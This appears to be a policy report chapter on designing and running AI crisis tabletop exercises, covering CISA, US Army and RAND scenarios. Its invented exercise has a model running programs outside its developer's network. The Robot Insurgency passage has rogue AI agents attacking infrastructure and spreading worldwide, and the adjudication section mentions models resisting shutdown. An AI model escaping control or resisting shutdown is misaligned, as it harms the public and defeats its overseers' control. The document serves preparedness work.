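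All but the smallest insurers have had to answer since 2017, and at least 90 percent do. One past scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, according to Carpenter and colleagues.

An AI version could use the grid attack, in which substations in three states fail in January and stay off for nine days. Insurers would know a good deal about burst pipes, spoiled food and closed factories, and the attackers' use of an AI model wouldn't change their calculations much. The method suits a blackout much better than a loss of control, where nobody can specify where the damage would occur. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might be global and trigger other catastrophes, on a far larger scale than the terrorism scenarios.

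The totals would also leave out much of the harm, including most deaths among uninsured people and most costs to public hospitals, because insurers count only what their policies cover. If many insurers used the same commercial model, hundreds of estimates could contain the same mistake.

Carpenter and colleagues also hope that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. This part of their argument is weaker, because the Treasury tells insurers to assume that the attack has happened. Their answers can show how much the attack would cost, but somebody would still have to forecast whether it is plausible.

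### Tying a forecast to a trigger

A forecast is most useful to planners when they agree in advance what they will do about it. They can agree to act when the forecast passes a threshold. For example, CISA could commit to sending specialists to the utilities most at risk if forecasters' pooled estimate of the chance of a grid attack in the coming year rises above 8 percent. Or planners can ask forecasters which observable event would change the risk most, and agree to act if that event happens.

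In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of biological risk that could have supplied a trigger of this kind. The institute asked specialists how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median answer was 0.3 percent per year. The specialists put the chance at 1.5 percent if AI models became as good as a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, and at about 0.4 percent if strong safeguards, including compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, were also in place. A health department could use these answers to plan to start screening when a model matches the virologists.

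Most of the specialists expected no model to pass before 2030, but one had passed by early 2025, before the study came out. A department that had scheduled its screening law for 2029 would have been four years late. The trigger was good but its forecast date was wrong, so planners should prepare the step it sets off as soon as they choose the trigger.

A warning sign is also useless if nobody has agreed what to do when it appears. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that proving the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. But naming it had not committed anyone to act when the proof came.

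Triggers based on a forecast can go off for bad reasons. In the week after the Riemann proof, the chance on prediction markets that another Millennium problem, P versus NP, would be solved before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50, which Mowshowitz thought was an overreaction. Planners could require a forecast to stay above the threshold for a month before they act, but in a fast crisis they may have only a month to act. The plan also has to name the method for pooling forecasts. The three invented forecasts of 2, 5 and 20 percent have a mean of 9 percent and a median of 5, so an 8 percent trigger goes off if the plan uses the mean but not if it uses the median.

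Also, if CISA's specialists make the utilities safer, the forecast may fall below 8 percent, and planners who apply the threshold literally would withdraw the specialists. A separate, lower threshold for withdrawing them would prevent this.

Finally, forecasters may change a forecast if they know what it will trigger. If a forecast above 8 percent would cost a department several million dollars, its officials have a reason to say 7 percent. Scoring their forecasts won't reveal this, because the attack they are forecasting is rare. Planners can reduce the temptation by getting the forecast from people outside the department.

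## Designing an exercise step by step

Once planners have chosen which disaster to rehearse, the designer decides what the exercise is for, who plays, what happens to them, how long it lasts and what gets recorded. It helps to make these decisions in that order. A designer who starts with the scenario may fail to invite the people who could learn from it.

CISA faced most of these choices in 2024, when it ran two AI exercises through the JCDC, its partnership with companies. More than 50 AI specialists from companies and agencies took part in the first, which lasted four hours and was held on 13 June at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents.

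### Purpose

An exercise can teach the players or the organisers, and it's hard to do both well at once. NATO divides wargames into learning games and analytical games. In a learning game, the organisers can give a hint to a player who has forgotten to warn the cloud company. In an analytical game, the hint would make the result less useful, because the organisers want to know whether anyone would remember without help.

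CISA used the first JCDC exercise mostly to find out what information companies and agencies should share after an attack on an AI system, how companies respond to an incident with several stages, and where everyone's plans had gaps. Clayton Romans, associate director of the JCDC, also wanted its older partners and the AI companies new to this work to have a common vocabulary, according to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*.

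CISA used the second exercise for a narrower purpose, to test its draft playbook for AI incidents with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their own systems. This order was sensible because the first exercise gave CISA material for the playbook, and the second let people who would have to use it point out problems with it.

Sponsors often want an exercise that proves their favourite plan works. Future of Security's *Wargaming for Security Analysis*, a set of course slides, advises designers to start with a question and to add a reviewer to attack the design. The question should have a possible answer that the sponsor would dislike, such as "Can a developer's duty manager reach somebody at CISA with the authority to act, within an hour, at night?" "Raise awareness of AI risks" is a poor objective because almost any meeting would achieve it. US exercise doctrine,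 published by FEMA, links objectives to the capabilities that evaluators assess during the exercise, so a designer who can't say what an evaluator should look for needs a better objective.

### Players

An exercise about shutting down a model needs both duty staff and a chief executive. Duty staff can't take a product offline, but they know which number on the contact list is out of date, and the chief executive probably doesn't. An exercise about exchanging technical warnings can do without the chief executive. Future of Security warns against players who don't match the authority or constraints of their roles. For example, a company might send a lobbyist to play its head of security, and the lobbyist might promise help that the engineers couldn't deliver.

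CISA invited a broad group to the first exercise. The participants it lists include OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, cloud companies, small firms that protect AI systems, and officials from the FBI, the NSA and the Defense and Justice departments. CISA doesn't name Anthropic, Google or Meta, but says other leading technology firms also took part. Cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed. Romans said afterwards, in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, that the exercise had helped CISA and the companies work out whom to contact at each other's organizations. Inviting fewer participants would have limited that benefit.

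In a large group, nobody gets to say much. If 50 people share four hours equally, each has less than five minutes, even without any speeches. Organisers can seat players at several tables and combine their answers later, but then nobody hears the whole discussion.

In *Thoughts*, Lucas, who took part in the exercise, praises CISA's work but argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem. A group like this may include a company's customers, competitors and suppliers, and the company would tell each of them different things. Lucas also suspects that channels may already exist, and that companies hold back because the risks of sharing seem to outweigh the benefits. Designers could test this by giving one company a specific fact, such as the name of a customer whose account attackers are using, and watching whom the company tells.

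### Should a company play itself?

When a company's own staff play the company, they use and practise their real procedures. If the duty manager doesn't know whom to call, that is a real finding about the company. CISA needed real companies because one of its objectives was to examine how they respond.

But the staff also have good reasons to look competent. They may be in the room with customers, competitors and officials who could later investigate them. A chief executive who would delay a report for two days to protect a share offering is unlikely to say so in front of regulators.

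An outsider, such as a former employee or an academic, can play a careless or frightened company without embarrassing anyone. But the outsider may portray the company inaccurately, for example by assuming that engineers can trace a fault in ten minutes when it would take them a week. Organisers can reduce this problem by inventing a company and having engineers from a real one advise the umpires.

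The choice between real staff and outsiders should depend on the purpose of the exercise. Real staff are better for testing a procedure, because they are the people who will use it. Outsiders are better for finding out how a company might behave when safety would cost it money.

### Scenario

The scenario for CISA's first exercise was a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Romans said it explored "threats we are seeing now". CISA split the scenario into three modules. With modules, a facilitator usually describes one stage of the incident and lets the players discuss it before describing the next.

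CISA most wanted to learn who would tell whom, given what people knew at each stage, and the breaks between modules let the organisers ask. Writing the modules in advance also guarantees that the players reach the end of the incident by lunchtime. When the threat is familiar, staff can use procedures they already have and are less likely to argue that it could never happen.

This design also has drawbacks. If the modules are fixed, the players get the third one whatever they decide in the first two, so a bad decision has no consequences for them. An exercise on the cyber threats of 2024 also couldn't show what a developer would do about a model that its own staff can't stop.

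If designers choose a stranger scenario, players may spend the first hour arguing about whether it is possible. Designers can have a few specialists check the scenario beforehand, then ask players to accept the premise and save their objections for the debrief. The premise should not answer the exercise's main question. For example, an exercise can't test whether monitoring would fail if the scenario states that it did.

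### Finding scenarios through hazard analysis

Government designers don't know a developer's safeguards well enough to guess how they might fail. The developer's staff do, but may think only of failures they have already seen. Mylius (2025) notes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that some leading developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic way of finding hazards.

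Mylius recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method common in aviation and other dangerous industries. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and map who or what controls each part of the system. For each control action, they ask how it could lead to harm if it doesn't happen, happens when it shouldn't, happens at the wrong time, or lasts the wrong length of time. Finally, they look for the causes of these failures.

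Suppose an AI developer's safeguard against criminals is to suspend their accounts. The four questions could produce four scenarios:

- *It doesn't happen.* Monitoring software flags an account on a Friday evening, and each of two teams thinks the other is dealing with it.
- *It happens when it shouldn't.* Staff suspend a power company that was testing its own defences, and the company loses the tool it uses to spot real attacks.
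- *It happens at the wrong time.* Staff suspend the account before they tell the police, so the criminals learn that somebody has noticed them.
- *It lasts for the wrong length of time.* The suspension ends automatically after 24 hours, while the investigators are still waiting for a reply from CISA.

None of these scenarios describes how to break into anything, and each raises a question that players can settle in an hour. In the first, for instance, they decide who is responsible, and in the third, whether the company should call the police before it acts.

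The analysis can take months. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and knowing about these from the start would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. To save time, a company preparing for one exercise could examine a single safeguard instead of the whole system.

The method finds ways a safeguard could fail but doesn't estimate how likely each one is, so planners still need forecasts to choose between them. The full list would also be useful to an attacker, so the company should keep it and give the organisers only the scenarios they need. But this lets the company hold back the scenarios that would embarrass it most. To limit this, an agency could ask for one scenario from each of the four questions, or have an outside specialist under a non-disclosure agreement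 pick from the full list.

### Injects

Before the exercise, the designer can write next to each inject who has to decide, what the choices are, and why a sensible person might pick each one. An inject with only one sensible choice merely informs the players. For example, "The media are reporting widespread concern" gives them nothing to do. The designer could instead write "A newspaper will publish at six o'clock and wants to know whether hospitals should stop using the model", which forces a decision and makes the players find out whose decision it is.

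The designer also chooses who receives each inject. Telling everybody at once is simple and keeps a large group together, but the organisers then learn only what information people say they would share. Giving the news to one player shows whether it reaches the others and how long that takes.

Designers tend to write too many injects because each one seems to make the crisis more realistic. Players then spend the morning reading messages. Future of Security recommends keeping one or two dilemmas and cutting the rest. Sending many messages makes sense only when the exercise is meant to test whether a control room can handle them.

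### Length and number of turns

A half-day exercise attracts senior people who wouldn't give up three days, but it leaves little time for discussion. The first JCDC exercise fit three modules into four hours, which allowed at most 80 minutes for each, and less after opening and closing remarks by CISA's director, Jen Easterly, and an FBI official. In that time, players can discover that they disagree about who should warn a customer, but they probably can't settle it.

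Longer exercises reveal problems that a half-day exercise can't. Over three days, as in Cyber Storm, staff get tired and hand over at the end of a shift to colleagues who missed the first phone call. This matters because a real AI incident could last for weeks.

In a game with turns, the designer also decides how much time each turn represents. A 40-minute turn could stand for an hour of an attack or a week of negotiations. More turns let players face the results of their earlier decisions, but two unhurried turns are usually better than five rushed ones. Discussions often overrun, and organisers then shorten the debrief, which is when players work out what went wrong. Designers can protect the debrief by fixing its start time and dropping the last inject if necessary.

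### Adjudication

If the players' decisions are going to change what happens next, somebody has to decide how. The blog post *Defence wargaming handbook [excerpt]* (2017) refers to the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook for the main options:

- In *free* adjudication, umpires use their own judgement. This is quick and can deal with an idea that nobody expected, but it depends on the umpires.
- In *rigid* adjudication, rules written in advance decide every result. Players can see that it's fair, but the rules can't cover a decision the designer didn't think of.
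- In *semi-rigid* adjudication, umpires start with the rules and can overrule them.
- In *consensual* adjudication, the players discuss the likely result and agree on it. This needs no equipment, but the most senior person may get their way.

The handbook warns that role play pushes a game towards free or consensual adjudication. This is a problem for AI exercises, most of which involve people playing officials and executives. A persuasive player can talk an umpire into a result that the facts don't support.

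Rigid rules suit a power grid, because engineers know how long a transformer takes to replace. They suit loss of control much less well, because nobody has good figures for how often a disobedient model would resist a shutdown, and any fixed probability, such as 30 percent, would be an opinion. Semi-rigid adjudication is probably the best compromise for such scenarios, with fixed rules for a hospital's backup systems and the adjudicators' judgement for the model's behaviour.

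Players stop taking an exercise seriously when the results seem arbitrary. Future of Security suggests a routine to avoid this. A player says what they will do and why it should work, somebody else says why it might fail, and the umpire decides what happens and describes the new situation. For example, a grid operator might say crews will reset five substations by hand. A colleague objects that snow has blocked the roads, and the umpire rules that two substations are working by nightfall. The note-taker writes down the reason for the ruling so that readers of the report can disagree with it.

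Problems like these are easier to fix if the designers find them before the day of the exercise. The British defence ministry's research laboratory (Dstl, 2019) describes four rounds of tests: the design team plays the game by itself, checks that all the parts work together, holds a trial exercise, and finally rehearses. Even for a half-day tabletop exercise, it's worth trying the hardest inject on a few colleagues. If they all make the same choice within a minute, the inject needs rewriting.

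### Secrecy marking

Designers should decide how the scenario will be classified or labelled before they write it, because that determines who can take part. A classified scenario excludes most of a developer's engineers. They can take part if the scenario is unclassified and has a red or amber Traffic Light Protocol label, but it will have to leave out some detail.

It's better to label the scenario, the injects and the notes separately than to give every page the strictest label that any one page needs, as organisers often do. The notes usually contain the companies' secrets, but the scenario may contain none. Every message should also carry the word "exercise", so that nobody who sees it on a colleague's screen reports it to the police as a real emergency.

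A few days after the first exercise, Axios reported that CISA had kept the simulated incident secret, as is standard for tabletops. CISA later posted a scenario document. WaterISAC, the American water industry's security network, recommended it to members in a notice titled *AI Preparedness/Resilience* as the one the players had used. Water companies that weren't in Reston could therefore run the exercise themselves. CISA's page on the series offers only the first scenario.

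### Facilitation and note-taking

The facilitator keeps time, brings in people who haven't spoken, and stops the group from spending too long on one detail. An official from the agency in charge would know the subject well as facilitator, but companies may be reluctant to criticise the agency's plan in front of its author. An outside moderator makes criticism easier but may not notice when an answer is wrong.

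When players get stuck in a learning exercise, the facilitator can ask "who else needs to know?", but in a test the facilitator should stay silent. If the facilitator says "you might want to call CISA", the organisers won't find out whether anyone would have called without the hint. In its handbook for tabletop exercises, CISA (2020) similarly advises evaluators, the people who watch and assess the players, to take detailed notes on plans and procedures and not to prompt players or answer their questions.

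According to *The Structure of Wargaming*, from the US Air Force's Air University, the notes have to record what the players did, why they did it and what happened as a result. Note-takers often leave out the players' reasons. A note such as "The developer waited three hours before calling CISA" doesn't show whether the staff had lost the number, had been told by a lawyer to wait, or didn't think the incident was serious. Each of those problems needs a different remedy.

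Most organisers will do better with one note-taker at each table and an agreement about who keeps the notes than with an audio recording. A recording would capture everything, but people speak less freely when they know a court might one day hear it.

### The after-action report

Work on the report begins with a *hot wash*, a discussion among players and facilitators immediately after play, while they still remember why they acted as they did. Under CISA's handbook, they discuss whether the exercise met its objectives, what went well, and what gaps they found. Politeness can keep people from criticizing openly, so it also helps to collect anonymous written comments.

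A useful report records specific problems and how they will be fixed. For example, it might say that nobody at the developer had a night-time phone number for CISA, that the head of security will get one by 1 March, and that somebody will call it in April to check. This is more useful than reporting that participants agreed on the importance of communication. Air University says that a credible report also explains the decisions that shaped the game, starting with the organisers' first conversation with the sponsor. Readers can then see whether a finding came from the players or from how the designer set up the problem.

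CISA put the lessons of the two JCDC exercises into its playbook. It doesn't seem to have published an after-action report on either exercise, although it did publish one on Cyber Storm IX. Outsiders therefore can't tell which advice came from a failure during an exercise, or how much the second exercise changed the draft. That matters to a company deciding whether to trust the playbook, because it can't distinguish the ideas that players tested from those that CISA's staff simply thought sensible.

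### The Army's exercises with executives

The US Army has also held two AI tabletop exercises with technology companies, but it wanted advice on what to invest in. Fourteen senior executives spent half a day at the Pentagon with officers and officials on 27 April 2026. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* names 12 of their companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. The other two companies asked to remain anonymous.

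The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, designed and moderated the exercise, which was set in 2027 during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. In the scenario, an adversary repeatedly used AI to attack the Army's networks, and the attacks adapted faster than human defenders could respond. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the executives had to address how AI agents could improve the Army's defences and what to do about weaknesses caused by old and mismatched systems.

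Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that each executive offered suggestions and then took questions, and that the organisers didn't attempt a blow-by-blow simulation. By NATO's standard, the event was closer to a seminar than a wargame, because the executives' ideas did not change what the adversary did next. The format was a reasonable way to collect advice, since it let the Army hear 14 opinions in half a day without umpires or rules. Asking for individual opinions also fits the advisory-committee law.

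The Army asked for advice from companies that had a commercial interest in its conclusions, because they might sell it tools. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said he wrote down 19 points and "none of them are a product", but the Army also planned to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

Eubank's main lesson was that the Army has to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents that act without human approval. His staff began working on a scale that would allow agents more freedom in a war than in peacetime. The Army is right to work on this question, but the exercise isn't evidence for any particular answer, because its scenario assumed from the start that human defenders were too slow. To test that assumption, the Army would need a game in which two teams face the same attacks, one with a human in charge of every response and the other with agents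 that act alone.

Less is known about the first exercise. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll hosted it for about 15 chief executives on 16 September 2025. The Army says their companies are worth more than $15 trillion combined, but its accounts don't name them or describe a scenario. The exercise led to Project ARIA, which the U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026) announced the following March. One of its teams is automating the Army's budget process, another is building a store of AI models for units in the field, and the third is using AI to predict which spare parts a depot in Alabama will need. These projects suggest that the first exercise was about modernising the Army and had little to do with emergencies.

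### An invented half-day exercise

The following exercise lasts four hours, like the first JCDC exercise, but the players' decisions have consequences. It tests whether a developer, its partners and the government can agree on who stops a model, who gets a warning, and who decides that the model is safe to restart.

In the scenario, a fictional developer has an unreleased model that writes software inside the company's network. One night, a cloud company notices programs running on its machines under the developer's account, although no employee started them. The only explanation in the papers is that "a fault in the company's controls" let the model act outside the developer's network. Players are not allowed to investigate the fault because none of their decisions depends on it.

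There are six roles, and each player gets a private card:

- *The developer's duty manager* can stop the model on the company's own machines, but not on the cloud company's.
- *The developer's chief executive* has promised investors that the model will launch in three weeks.
- *The cloud company's security chief* can switch off any machine, but has promised customers uninterrupted service.
- *A hospital group's operations director* relies on some of the same machines for laboratory results, and needs an hour to change over to paper.
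- *CISA's duty officer* can warn other organisations, but can't order a private company to do anything.
- *The head of testing at the Commerce Department's AI centre* tested an earlier version of the model but has no power to forbid its use.

A real duty manager plays the duty manager, because the exercise tests a procedure that duty managers would have to follow. A retired executive plays the chief executive, and is freer to prioritize the launch than a serving one would be. The umpires play the model, the press and anyone else the players try to call.

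| Time | What happens | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | The facilitator explains the rules and the amber+strict label, and hands out the cards. | |
| 08:50 | The cloud company's security chief calls the developer's duty manager about the programs. In the game it is 2 a.m. on a Wednesday. | |
| 09:00 | **Inject 1**, to the duty manager only: the company's records show that the unreleased model started the programs. Nobody knows why, or what else it has done. | Does the developer tell the government now, or wait until it understands the cause? |
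| 09:40 | The umpires announce the results. | |
| 09:50 | **Inject 2**, to the duty manager and the security chief: the developer has stopped the model on its own machines, but the programs at the cloud company are still running. The only quick way to stop them is to switch off machines that the hospital group also uses. | Who gives the order, and does the hospital group get an hour's warning first? |
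| 10:35 | The umpires announce the results, and the players take a break. | |
| 10:55 | **Inject 3**, to everyone: two days have passed and the programs have stopped. The chief executive wants to restart the model so that the launch can go ahead. The Commerce Department's centre needs five more days to test it. | Who decides whether the model is safe to restart, and on what evidence? |
| 11:35 | Players and facilitators hold the hot wash. | |
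| 12:10 | The facilitator reads out the corrective actions, and each one gets an owner and a date. | |
| 12:30 | The exercise ends. | |

The adjudication is semi-rigid. If the developer waits after the first inject, CISA's duty officer hears the news from the cloud company and begins the second turn without knowing that a model is involved. If the developer calls at once, the duty officer asks what the model has done, and the duty manager can't answer. Either choice makes the next turn harder, so players can't look for the one the organisers want.

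If the players switch the machines off immediately after the second inject, the hospital group goes without laboratory results for six hours and has to send ambulances elsewhere. If they give the group an hour to prepare, an umpire rolls a die, and on a one or a two the programs reach another customer. The umpires should say that these odds are invented. The odds are meant to make the delay feel risky, and nobody should quote them afterwards as an estimate.

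The third inject uses no dice. The centre's agreements with developers are voluntary, so the chief executive can restart the model on Friday afternoon if nobody persuades her to wait. Players may look for a rule that stops her and find none, or they may agree on a test the model must pass first. The note-takers should record who proposed the test and who accepted it, because the agreement could become a line in a real contingency plan.

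The exercise can show that nobody knows who should order the switch-off, but not how a real model would behave, because the umpires decide that the programs keep running until somebody stops them. It also puts everyone in the same building in the morning, although the scenario starts at 2 a.m., so it doesn't test how quickly they could be reached at night. Organisers could test that separately and cheaply by ringing the real duty numbers one night and timing how long it takes to reach somebody who can make a decision.

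## What exercises for senior officials have found

RAND has probably run more AI crisis exercises for senior officials than any other organisation. Rich Girven, who works on these "Day After AGI" exercises, wrote in autumn 2025 that the team had held 52 sessions in the previous year, using nine scenarios. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers don't agree on the definition.

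Each session lasts two hours, half as long as the invented exercise above. Ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet secretaries and agency heads who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss the options their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. The crisis usually gets worse in a second turn, and the players repeat these steps.

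The second turn doesn't depend on what the players decided in the first, since RAND is mainly interested in what they argue about. Its note-takers record the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished the government had, and the plans they wished someone had already written. Players don't have to prepare, so RAND can repeat a scenario with new people and see which arguments come up again.

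### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that RAND ran four times over about two months, beginning in the spring of 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

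All four groups discussed who had carried out the attack, because nearly everything else depended on the answer. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so acting on a wrong guess would be hard to undo.

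Players therefore looked for "no-regret" responses, meaning steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The "no-regret" label is too generous for isolating data centres, because players said they didn't know how much economic and social damage their emergency measures would do, and an isolated data centre could also hold a hospital's records.

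A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their goals.

After that, players saw China less as a suspect and more as a necessary partner. Players in every group said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and that a back channel to Beijing should exist before such a crisis. Every group also wanted to attack the agents, but nobody was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four groups assumed the agents had already got into much of the world's infrastructure, perhaps too deeply to be removed, so they wanted backup systems for services such as finance,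 food and health care.

The players found it harder to decide what to say to the agents, or whether to say anything. A threat works only if the opponent has something to lose, and the players did not know what these agents valued. They asked for research on what might motivate a rogue AI agent and how to communicate with one. They also suggested writing rules of engagement (rules on when and how armed forces may use force) for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

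In the first turn, the two groups that discussed the public mostly wanted to prevent panic. In the second, they considered what citizens might do for themselves. Some players thought the government might ask people to destroy machines that could be dangerous. Others replied that this would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery, and neither group settled the question.

One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the world's telecommunications, so officials might have no reliable way to reach companies, allies or the public. Nearly everything the players wanted to do in the second turn required reaching them. The other three groups don't seem to have raised the problem, which is a good reason to run a scenario more than once.

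Players in all four groups wanted the ability to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything, and said the government was currently bad at this. To do it, the government would have to know which machines are in use and get help from the companies that make, sell and operate them, including companies abroad. Some players wanted physical off switches, since a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over a network. Players in two groups worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

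The players mainly wanted expertise from AI developers. The government would need people who could quickly study a captured copy of the agent, and most of those people work for private companies. Some players suggested a partnership that officials could activate at short notice, and others suggested a team inside the government. In every group, at least some players thought that only AI could defend against attacks like these, so they wanted a plan to keep AI research going during the crisis. Such a plan would conflict with isolating data centres, because the research needs them too.

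The players were less senior than the members of the committee they represented. Of the 50 people in the four sessions, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session consisted entirely of officials, but another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Some of the results therefore show what analysts think officials would do. Smith and colleagues often report how many groups raised a point but don't compare the group of officials with the others.

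The importance of attribution also comes partly from the scenario, which hides the culprit and then reveals it. The more informative result is that players found their preferred responses incompatible. RAND planned to run the scenario again and might give players some of what they had asked for, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly. That would be a better test, since these additions could help less than players expected.

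### Viral Uplift

RAND used a different disaster and a larger group for *Viral Uplift*, a scenario in which a virus generated with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject specialists.

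The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which could include testing sewage for unfamiliar viruses or detecting unusual clusters of hospital patients. This is easy to agree on because it works the same way whether a virus was designed with AI, leaked from a laboratory or spread from bats. It doesn't prevent a release, though, and early warning helps only if somebody can make a vaccine or a treatment.

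According to a digest of the report, ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), participants thought containing the AI capabilities themselves was probably infeasible. They preferred to build resilience through more medical countermeasures, better threat detection, and partnerships between government and business.

They disagreed about how much AI changes the biological threat. Some saw it as a force multiplier, which would mean it mostly helps people who could already make a weapon. Others saw it as a game changer. A government that takes the first view can watch a fairly short list of hostile states and known groups, but the list becomes far too long to watch if AI lets people with little training make a pathogen.

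A related dispute was whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who would misuse them. Restrictions can hinder attackers the authorities don't know about, but they also slow down researchers who use the same models to design vaccines, and they fail once a capable model is freely available. Intelligence work against particular groups doesn't hinder researchers, but it misses unknown attackers, such as a student working in a garage. The digest reports that participants saw a need for both, which is sensible but doesn't settle what a department with a limited budget should fund first.

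Participants also had to consider when a biological incident should lead to retaliation. This is harder to decide when the incident is an accident, as in the scenario. If a virus escapes from a foreign state's laboratory and kills thousands of Americans, the state has done enormous harm without attacking anyone. Threats of punishment might make other states more careful, or they might lead a state to hide the next leak for longer.

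The participants' demands on AI companies are vaguer than their demands on government. Shenk and colleagues highlight surveillance, intelligence work and monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, which are mainly government tasks. Their summary lists no specific demands on developers. The players who wanted to restrict models would need a lot from developers, such as checks on who is using a model for virology and a promise not to release the weights of a model that passed a danger threshold. "Partnership" could mean any of these measures or just a regular meeting.

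In 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, held a similar discussion that included industry. NTI (2025) describes the event, a tabletop exercise on AI and biology at the Munich Security Conference for senior leaders from governments, companies, universities and think tanks. The report praises Anthropic for working to reduce the risks but warns that other companies may not be as responsible. It also judges that the institutions behind the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, are too weak and slow to deal with the problem. If both judgements are right, a voluntary partnership would work best with companies that are already trying to reduce the risks, though other companies need it more.

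### FlowGPT in Germany, the Netherlands and France

In the American exercises the government was mostly an outsider trying to find out what an AI system could do, while in RAND Europe's exercises it shared the blame. RAND Europe developed its exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and held one each with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

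In the first turn of the exercise, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting its own failure and damaging what it regards as a strategic asset. In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appears, which anyone can download and run. It is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safeguards. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but it has nobody to pressure over the new model.

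The officials debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, which took time they could have spent responding. Afterwards they wanted thresholds, agreed in advance, for when an AI incident counts as a national crisis. It is particularly hard to tell when a steady rise in cybercrime has become a crisis, because no day looks very different from the one before. A plan could use a numerical trigger, such as three hospitals being unable to admit patients in the same week.

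They also had no reliable way to judge the model's risks for themselves, so they depended on whatever assessments the developer chose to share, which might be biased. They wanted independent technical staff and a regular flow of information from developers, and suggested that public funding and procurement would give them leverage to get that information. This leverage would be stronger before a crisis than during one, because a ministry can make a grant conditional on access to test results, but threatening to withdraw the grant after the attacks begin endangers its own investment.

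One advantage of the open-weight model is that officials wouldn't need permission to test it. A government with its own specialists could download it that afternoon and see what it could do. The call for independent technical capacity is therefore more useful in the second turn than the call for information from developers, which does little about a company that has already released its model's weights.

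The officials had no basic assessment of how exposed their infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Their proposals ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical systems. Shamir and colleagues report that players found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning or silence. For example, a hospital can act on a message that tells it which remote-access program to switch off.

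Players also discussed whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. They needed other countries' help because the models and the attacks crossed borders, but negotiations were too slow to secure it during the crisis. They wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

RAND Europe's summary treats the three countries together, so it doesn't show whether German, Dutch and French officials made different choices. There is some reason to expect that they did. The premise fits France best, because the French state's investment bank has put money into Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models. French players could easily picture the company they were asked to act against, so they might have found it harder to be strict than Dutch or German players, who had to imagine one.

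### Races between states and companies

Most governments share an interest in stopping criminals and runaway agents, but in another RAND scenario the danger is a rival getting ahead. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six sessions. In the scenario, American intelligence first reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims that its own system has achieved AGI, and asks for the government's direct support.

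The players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. The company had a reason to exaggerate, since it was asking for help, and its claim was hard to check without an agreed definition of AGI. Players who defined AGI differently also disagreed about how much time the government had to act.

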